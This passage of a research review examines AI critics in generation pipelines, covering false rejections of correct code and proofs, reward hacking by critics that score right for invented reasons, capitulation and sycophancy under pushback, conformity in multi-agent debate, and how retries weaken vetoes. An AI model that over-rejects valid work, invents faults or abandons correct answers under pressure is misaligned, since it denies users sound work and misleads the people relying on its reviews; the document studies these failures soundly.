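| Original program | Critic's version | What happens to the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same way | Overturned, because the fix was unnecessary |
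| Passes | Fails | Overturned, because the fix would have broken the program |
| Fails | Passes | Stands |
| Fails | Fails | The critic judges again, up to twice, using only the collection's tests |

The filter cut average false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases, because some buggy programs passed the tests. But a developer who already has good tests can run them on the original program without using a critic. The filter is more useful if it also works with tests that a reviewer could write from the description.

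### Newer models and wrong labels

These five models are now dated. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the longest prompt and the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs that the collections label correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results.

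Some of those rejections were right. Farrag checked the labels with stricter tests and dropped the programs that failed. On the rest, false rejections rose by 5.4 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 10%, when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the rejected programs labelled correct, and found defects in 79. With those labels corrected, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

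The corrected false-rejection rates may be too low. If a researcher rechecks only the programs that critics rejected, the corrections can only lower the rate. Even so, an apparent false rejection can result from an error in the answer key, so developers should check some of these cases before they make a critic more lenient.

Farrag also found that Jin and Chen's released code never ran the MBPP tests, which weakens the evidence for their filter on that collection. In the new study, with tests hidden from the critics, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections, a smaller share than in the original.

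The longer prompt now looks like a better trade-off. If ten of 100 programs were buggy, it would add about two false rejections and supply about nine fixes that pass the tests. About 65% of its rejections would be right. If only two were buggy, that share would fall to about a quarter, for the same reason that most medication alerts are false.

Critics still differ widely in how often they reject correct work. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

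Critics that review larger pieces of real software may make the opposite error more often. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. The critics could run code and write their own tests. Their instructions were to reject a change only if it missed a requirement or had a significant functional defect, and to treat remarks about style as advice.

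Across 315 reviews of correct changes, the critics made 27 false rejections, or about 9%. But they accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting. Shen and colleagues chose wrong changes that had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so these were harder to catch than planted bugs. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked for more than the task required, so the critics may have been right to accept some of them.

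### Why critics invent faults

The wording of a request can suggest that something is wrong. Farrag points out that AI assistants tend to agree with the premise of a request, which might explain why they edit correct code when asked to find and fix a defect. Jin and Chen's longest prompt gives a model two more tasks if it answers no and none if it answers yes. Jin and Chen did not try several wordings of each prompt, so their results cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having to explain.

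Training can also reward a critic for finding faults. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, and raters then compared critiques of those programs. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist.

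OpenAI's researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They had CriticGPT write many critiques of a program and chose among them by a quality score plus a bonus for pointing out more problems. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones.

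The mix of correct and flawed examples in training also affects how often a critic rejects correct work. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge mathematical proofs. When they added difficult examples, most of them flawed, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. After they added about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired, the share rose to 81.4%. The test used only 94 proofs, but training that includes little correct work does little to teach a critic to accept it.

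A critic can also learn to invent faults when its trainers check its verdicts but not its reasons.

### Checking that the fault exists

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this happened while the Chinese company DeepSeek was training a critic of mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score *s*, which was 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic listed the faults it found and predicted a score *s*′. If it used the right format, its reward was

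1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Under this rule, a critic that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns the full reward of 1, even if the error it describes does not exist. A generator that acts on the critique will then revise a correct step and leave the real error in place.

DeepSeek's researchers changed the reward in three steps.

1. Experts read the critic's analyses and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score.
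2. The researchers trained a second model to predict these grades from the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis.
3. They trained the critic again, and this time multiplied its old reward by the second model's grade.

If the proof deserves 0 and the critic gives it 0 because of an imaginary fault, the critic's reward now falls from 1 to 0. If the critic finds the real fault but gives the proof 0.5, it can still earn 0.5. The reward multiplies the two parts, so a correct score cannot make up for an imaginary fault.

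The average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its predicted scores did not change. But the second model assigned those grades, and the critic had just been trained to get high grades from it. Grades from experts would have been stronger evidence. The old reward already penalised rejecting a valid proof, and the unchanged accuracy suggests that the critic learned to give better reasons for its verdicts but not to make fewer false rejections.

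The second model can protect valid proofs more directly by checking objections before they count. To label new proofs without experts, Shao and colleagues had the critic analyse each proof several times. The second model repeatedly checked any fault the critic reported, and the fault counted only if most checks confirmed it. A proof got full marks if no fault survived. If some faults survived but too few of the analyses reporting them supported the lowest score, the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. This resembles the internet engineers' rule that an objection needs a reason that others can examine. The method works because checking an alleged fault is usually easier than finding one.

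For hard competition problems, the researchers revised each proof until it passed 64 separate checks or reached the limit of 16 rounds. As with the 70 clearances in Oakland, even a small chance of error at each check could stop many valid proofs.

### How often critics reject valid proofs

Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 888 proofs that experts had judged. They picked proofs on which another model's repeated checks disagreed, so the models should make fewer errors on ordinary proofs. The models date from before August 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

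| Critic | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

Most of these critics were more likely to accept a flawed proof than to reject a valid one. Which critic is best depends on how many of the proofs are flawed and how much harm each kind of error does. With four valid proofs for every flawed one, GPT-5.5 is a better critic than Claude Opus 4.8 only if accepting a flawed proof does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a valid one.

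GPT-5.5 became much stricter on harder material. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, it rejected about 47% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4%. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the flawed proofs, but also more of the valid ones.

In one set of results, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated customary omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Unlike the false claims about logic in Jin and Chen's study, these objections can point to faults that are real but trivial. Anyone checking an objection therefore has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to justify a rejection, as well as whether it exists.

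A correct rejection can still mislead the generator if the critic gives the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% of all the flawed proofs were rejected for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, a generator that followed the critique might have repaired the wrong thing.

Kong and colleagues also rewarded their own critic for its reasons. It then rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, up from 67.3% when only the verdict was rewarded, and the share of valid proofs it accepted hardly changed. They then required eight passes by the final critic to agree before accepting a proof. This lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas eight independent reviewers who each accepted 81.4% would have unanimously accepted just 19%. The passes mostly repeated one another's verdicts, so requiring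 agreement rejected few additional valid proofs but still accepted 15% of the flawed ones.

### Judging research proposals

Judging which of two research projects is more worth doing is much harder than checking whether a program works or a proof is valid. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals.

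Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question matched another researcher's 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap between the scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the time.

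The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the others did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. Thinking longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not consistently help the other models.

Some models changed their stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by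 17 percentage points.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and information, but this would make a critic's reviews in a pipeline slower and more expensive.

A 60% success rate at choosing between two proposals gives only a rough idea of how useful such a critic's veto would be, because vetoing a single proposal is a different task. If the critic judged 60% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones correctly, then among 80 good and 20 bad proposals it would stop 32 good ones and 12 bad ones. Its objection would raise the chance that a proposal was bad from 20% to only 27%, compared with 64% for the reviewer in the earlier example. Even before counting the time spent answering its objections, the veto would do more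 harm than good unless the harm from a bad proposal was at least 2.7 times the benefit from a good one.

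## Language models that give way under criticism

When a critic wrongly rejects a correct answer, the generator can defend the answer or replace it with a wrong one. Replacing it without new evidence is **capitulation**. A critic also capitulates if it drops a valid objection just because the generator argues back, and the review then fails to catch the error.

### What a second attempt gains and loses

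*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which a model reconsiders its answer without new evidence. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and puzzles about correlation and causation (Corr2Cause). Each model received the question, its own answer and an instruction to check that answer, and then answered again.

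Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision therefore gains (1 − *a*)*r* and loses *ah*, so

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Suppose the recovery rate is 35% and the harm rate is 5%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 points and loses 2.5, so its accuracy rises by 15 points. A model that starts at 90% gains 3.5 points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls by 1 point. Gains and losses balance when the starting accuracy *a* equals *r*/(*r* + *h*), which here is 87.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's results on BoolQ are close to the second case. It started at 89%, corrected 35% of its errors, changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones and ended 1.1 points lower.

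Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang reports. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, where every model started at 78% or higher, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, where most started below 50%. The formula predicts this pattern, although the GSM8K instructions also told some models to keep their answer unless they found a definite error.

In the largest changes, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56% to 84% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91% to 30% on BoolQ, well below chance. Zhang counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so some of these changes may reflect formatting more than reasoning. A large gain can also hide new errors. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, yet it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

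The wording of the instruction also affects how much accuracy falls. Eleven models reconsidered the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep an answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a mild request to double-check. Pressing the models harder to change their answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

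### Deciding when to revise

Zhang also tried a gate, a small program that uses the first answer to determine whether to ask for a second. If the recovery and harm rates were always 35% and 5%, the gate should ask for a revision whenever the first answer has less than an 87.5% chance of being right. In practice the rates vary from one answer to another, and a model may have low confidence in an answer without being able to improve it.

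| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

A gate helps when a model makes both useful and harmful changes on the same task and something about the first answer predicts which kind it will make. This seems to have been true of Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the improvement came from revising, and for Qwen3-Coder-30B the gate eliminated the improvement. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

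Zhang cites a 2023 paper in which Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The newer results are more mixed, but they still give little reason to make every model revise every answer.

A critic also acts as a gate, because the generator revises only what the critic rejects. Suppose a critic rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the generator starts at 90% accuracy with the same recovery and harm rates as before. Accuracy rises by 2.7 points instead of falling by 1. But if the generator abandons half of the right answers the critic rejects, accuracy falls by about 1.4 points. A fairly good critic can therefore lower a pipeline's accuracy if the generator abandons right answers too readily.

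### When someone argues back

Small models give in easily. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters by asking them trivia questions and then challenging their answers with scripted objections. The models changed 42% and 43% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and corrected only about 13% of their errors. At those rates, challenging a model lowers its accuracy if it starts above about 23%.

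A model can also withdraw an answer without offering another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which covers eight models, warns that counting withdrawals together with switches to a different answer can reverse a comparison. In a pipeline, if a generator withdraws a correct repair to the payroll program, the old fault remains, but if it substitutes a bad repair, it may add a new one.

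In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models judge an argument differently when it is presented as a challenge. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model the other's answer. They either presented that answer as a follow-up to the model's own or showed both answers side by side and asked the model to choose. The table averages the results for eight models from 2024 and 2025.

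| How the model met the other answer | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up in formal wording, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure?" and a different answer | 43% | 65% |
| A flat statement of what the answer should be | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models gave up more right answers when the full rebuttal came as a follow-up than when they judged it side by side with the original answer. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The most persuasive challenge was a flat statement with no reasons. The models were still somewhat sensitive to the quality of the arguments. When another model scored them on a 25-point scale, successful rebuttals averaged 0.9 points higher than the original answers, and failed ones averaged 2.6 points lower.

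A critic that receives a generator's reply is in a similar position to these models. Suppose a critic first objects to 90% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones, then drops its objections at the rates in the table. If the generator sends its full reasoning as a follow-up, the critic still stops about 50% of the bad proposals and 7% of the good ones. If the critic instead compares its objection with the reply side by side, it stops 62% of the bad proposals and 9% of the good ones. Giving way removes many false rejections, but also much of the protection against bad proposals. Kim and Khashabi recommend putting the dispute to the model in a new session, which a pipeline can do by resetting the critic's memory. However, they tested answers to exam questions, and a critic might defend an objection to code more firmly.

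*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes long adversarial conversations designed to make frontier models give up basic commitments. Some newer models withstood personal pressure that had worked on earlier ones, and gave way only after philosophical arguments, such as the claim that a model's knowledge is second-hand because it comes from training. Every model eventually abandoned or suspended a commitment. But the researchers were looking for at least one approach that worked, so we can't infer from their result how often a current model would give way in ordinary work, or to another model.

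### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

In a **multi-agent debate**, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. The group then votes, or a judge decides. Developers hope the models will catch one another's mistakes, but a model that reads a wrong answer may adopt it.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured how often models that begin a debate in disagreement, with at least one of them right, fail to all agree on the right answer by the end. They call this the **disagreement collapse** rate. They also measured how often a model abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, which they call the negative agreement rate.

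The experiments used two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When two copies of Llama debated common-sense questions, 86% of their useful disagreements collapsed. The rate was 49% with three copies and 41% with two copies and a judge. These figures overstate capitulation, because a debate also counts as collapsed if one model keeps the right answer and the other never accepts it.

Yao and colleagues' results are more favourable to debate than their summary, which says that agreeable models make debate less accurate than a single model. On a harder test of general knowledge, all four of their three-model groups beat their best member by 2 to 7 points, even without a judge. On common-sense questions there was hardly any difference. But the comparison was with one model answering alone, so some of the gain may have come from voting rather than debate.

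They also instructed the debaters to play different roles, from a "peacemaker" who seeks agreement to a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees. Groups of peacemakers generally did worst, and the best groups usually mixed the two. The effect was modest, with a gap of at most 5.9 points between the best and worst combinations. Changing the judge's instructions in the same way made little difference.

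Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used better controls. Teams of ten copies of the same small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) had three rounds to answer hard arithmetic and science questions, and decided by vote. In the debate condition, each copy read what the other nine wrote. In one control, the copies revised their answers alone. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether extra text alone is enough to change the results.

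| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: revising alone | Accuracy: unrelated reasoning | How often a debater adopted the most common answer | Tokens used in debate, compared with revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 73% | 3.4 times |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 27% | 2.2 times |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 58% | 3.3 times |
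| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 86% | 2.8 times |
| Science, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 81% | 2.2 times |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 70% | 2.7 times |

Debate never beat revising alone, and it used two to three times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Most of the extra tokens came from reading the other copies' reasoning. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant, and every row except the first is based on only 100 questions.

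Conformity explains only part of the damage. Ministral seldom followed the majority in arithmetic, yet it abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the other copies. Reading unrelated reasoning cut its accuracy from 48% to 31%, so more than half of the loss may have come from the longer text rather than the opinions in it. Following a majority can also help, when the majority is right. In arithmetic, Qwen's copies corrected 19% of their errors after reading the others and changed only 7% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but revising without reading the others still gave better results.

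Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a similar comparison with three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B again, using groups of three copies. Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. Debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than copies that reflected alone for the same number of rounds. Over longer debates, three copies had close to the value of one independent opinion. A developer who treats their agreement as three separate approvals would be counting shared errors as independent ones, the mistake described earlier.

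Batra and colleagues also interrupted models just after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, it had already given the new one at this point in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it was reflecting alone. The reasoning it wrote afterwards often justified a choice it had already made after reading the others' messages, so a well-argued change of mind is weak evidence that a model weighed the arguments.

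A single dissenter can make a large difference. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer. Llama then gave that answer to 76% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. When one of the three models argued for the right answer instead, Llama gave the wrong answer to only 5%. Stating the right answer without an argument had 80% to 90% of the same effect. Llama seems to have responded more to which answers had support than to the reasons for them, and a dissenter with a wrong answer might be persuasive too.

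### An AI manager in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real business in which one model supervised another. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that they called Claudius. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. In the second phase they added a manager model named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

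Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Some of the leniency had moved from discounts and free items to refunds and credits, just as blocked political decisions move to other channels.

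The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. The company had also switched to newer models, improved their instructions and given Claudius better tools, and the staff had grown tired of asking for deals. Without a comparison period in which only the manager changed, nobody can separate the manager's effect from the others. The approval rate does not prove that Seymour gave way either, because some customers may have deserved a refund and Seymour may never have objected to many of the requests.

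Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. A required procedure worked better than having Seymour as manager. After Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, its offers became more realistic.

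### Does training make models too agreeable?

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree.

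Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Their idealised version of training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states something false, and every answer that agrees has a reward *g* higher than every answer that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(*βg*). If *βg* is 1, a 20% chance of agreeing rises to 40%. If corrections score higher by the same amount, it falls to 8%. A model with no chance of agreeing before training still has none afterwards, so this kind of training can strengthen an existing tendency to agree but cannot create one.

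Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that training can make a model too agreeable towards users, but also that it often makes it less so.

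Kumarappan and Mujoo doubt that such training explains why models give way to one another. They compared trained assistants from four model families with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. The base models gave way at least as often as the assistants in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, a Qwen base model adopted the wrong answer 92% of the time, and the trained version did so 38% of the time.

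The two findings are compatible because Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with a user, while Kumarappan and Mujoo studied agreement with other models. A base model continues whatever text it sees, so it may repeat a wrong answer after reading it three times. Training can weaken that tendency and still teach the model to defer to people. However, all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models were small, and their questions were multiple-choice, which makes copying easy.

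Zhang's results also suggest that agreeableness isn't the whole explanation. Many models in that study changed correct answers to wrong ones even though nobody had told them they were wrong, perhaps because a request to check suggests an error or because a second attempt brings new chances to make one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports a pattern of internal activity linked to capitulation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the pattern cut the model's rate of switching answers by about 27%, leaving most of the switching unexplained.

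Developers can estimate how much pressure contributes in their own pipeline by comparing how often the generator makes correct answers wrong after a neutral request to check them and after a critic claims, without evidence, that they are wrong. Agreeableness could account for the difference between the two rates, but wording the criticism more gently would not prevent the errors that a neutral request already causes.

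## Building a reviewed pipeline that neither stalls nor approves everything

A reviewed pipeline can deadlock without anyone noticing. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a system they built to work on an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what share of a two-way exchange of bits an adversary can erase before one side can no longer recover the other's message. One model wrote proofs, and three critics from different companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed each proof it claimed to have finished. The system would accept a proof only if all three approved. It was also **fail-closed**, meaning it treated an error or an unreadable reply from a critic as a refusal.

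Each rule is cautious by itself, but together they made approval almost impossible. Twelve proofs reached the critics over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694. For ten of them, Claude's critic returned an error or nothing the software could read. The software recorded these as ordinary refusals and alerted nobody, and the runs finished normally.

The fault changed no result, because GPT's critic read all 12 proofs and rejected every one. But a correct proof would also have failed in ten of those reviews.

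Relying on one critic could have been worse. Gemini's critic approved three proofs that purported to settle the problem, and GPT's critic rejected all three. A system with only Gemini's critic would have announced a solution three times. No expert has checked those proofs, but the problem is still open. Requiring any two approvals would also have stopped all three proofs, so unanimity wasn't necessary.

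### What retries do to a veto

Most pipelines let the generator try again after a rejection, which makes a veto weaker than it looks. Suppose three critics must all approve an output, and each independently rejects 30% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A correct output then has a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing a round, and a wrong one has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). The table shows what happens if the generator keeps resubmitting the same output and the critics judge it afresh each time.

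| Rounds allowed | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of approvals that are wrong, if 10% of outputs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 72% | 2.4% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 3.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 99% | 7.7% | 41% |

After three rounds, 28% of correct outputs are still stuck. After ten, nearly all of them have been approved, but almost ten times as many wrong outputs get through as after one round. The last column matters most for hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. If 80% of outputs were correct, only about 2% of approvals would be wrong even after ten rounds.

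A strict rule with a few retries can do better than a lenient rule without them. If two approvals out of three are enough, 78% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones pass in a single round. If approval must be unanimous but outputs get up to four rounds, 81% of correct outputs and 3% of wrong ones pass, though this can take four times as many reviews.

This advantage disappears if the critics repeat their verdicts, because a correct output that they reject once will stay rejected. In practice, the generator also changes its work between rounds. It may repair a real fault or spoil a correct answer, and whether accuracy rises depends on the balance of recovery and harm described earlier. It may also produce a version with a fault the critics can't detect.

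### ProofCouncil's fresh critics

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to stop a critic from being swayed by its earlier discussions. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a mathematical proof, and another copy, the critic, reviews each version. The critic usually remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the writer has answered its objections, but the system erases that memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts the proof, a fresh critic must confirm the decision. The system also stops when it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

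ProofCouncil took part in a test by First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. At least two expert referees graded each proof without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems with at most minor corrections needed, the best result among the four systems.

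On the tenth problem, the critic with memory accepted seven versions of the proof, and fresh critics rejected all seven. The referees later found that the submitted proof needed major revisions, so the fresh critics were right. With only one problem and no controlled comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from memory and how much from asking again. Asking repeatedly also increases the risk of a wrong confirmation. If a fresh critic has a 10% chance of confirming a flawed proof, seven independent requests have a 52% chance of producing at least one confirmation.

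The opposite error occurred on the third problem. The critic rejected every version of the proof, but ProofCouncil submitted one anyway, and the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. If ProofCouncil had submitted only approved proofs, it would have solved at most five problems.

On the eighth problem, the critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim its references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later showed the same proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. The model recognised how serious the gap was only after reading the human solution. A fresh critic would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have been no better at judging the gap.

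A fresh critic also can't easily correct a misreading that it shares with the author. Mathematicians gave ProofCouncil 30 of their own open problems and reported back on 21 of the results. Two of those solved an easier problem than the mathematician had intended. The reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, and they judged five to be complete solutions.

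ProofCouncil cost about $350 per First Proof problem. Asking GPT-5.5 Pro once cost about $12 and solved four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered. In October 2026, a newer version of ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). The two extra solutions therefore cost about $926 each.

These comparisons do not isolate the critic's contribution, because ProofCouncil's author could also consult other models and run specialised mathematical software, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from three companies in the newer version. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

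### A team of rivals in financial analysis

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, sold by Isotopes AI, that divides the analysis of companies' financial data among more than 50 specialised agents. A planner sets out the steps and the criteria for success, and the user approves both before work begins. Some agents then write and run code, and critics built on another company's models check the code, the charts and the final output.

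Any critic can veto the work in its own field. A veto sends the work back to the same team to try again under the same plan. If the team keeps failing, the system asks the user for a new plan. It also refers the matter to people if critics reject the work for contradictory reasons or an action would break a policy.

The table shows the results of 522 customer sessions.

| What happened | Sessions | Share |
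|---|---|---|
| Critics approved the first version | 130 | 24.9% |
| Critics of code or charts objected, and a later version succeeded | 344 | 65.9% |
| The critic of the final output objected, and a later version succeeded | 7 | 1.3% |
| The user rejected the result | 41 | 7.9% |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count the first three rows as successes, for a success rate of 92.1%, and say that the critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. Neither error rate is reliable. The 75% includes every session in which a critic intervened, even if the first version was right. The 7.9% includes only results that users rejected, so it excludes mistakes users didn't notice.

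Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false rejections, but suggest that these correct themselves because later rounds move towards approval. But the table of retries shows that faulty work also becomes more likely to pass with each round.

In the 392 sessions where critics intervened, retries used 38.6% of the credits and 21.8% of the processing time. The 109 sessions that needed at least six extra rounds used 68% of the retry credits. Customers paid for these credits, so they also paid for any needless rejections.

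All the authors work at Isotopes AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the result, but they ran one test with a known answer. The system had to match nine invoices against a company's expenses and find a $40 discrepancy. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with six of ten for a single model. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance with so few trials. When the researchers asked the single model to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, it switched to a wrong answer in three.

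### Recording a missing verdict

A critic that returns an error has not judged the proposal, so a pipeline should record three outcomes: approval, rejection and no verdict. The pipeline can still stop when there is no verdict, but the next step is then to repair or replace the critic, because the generator has nothing to revise.

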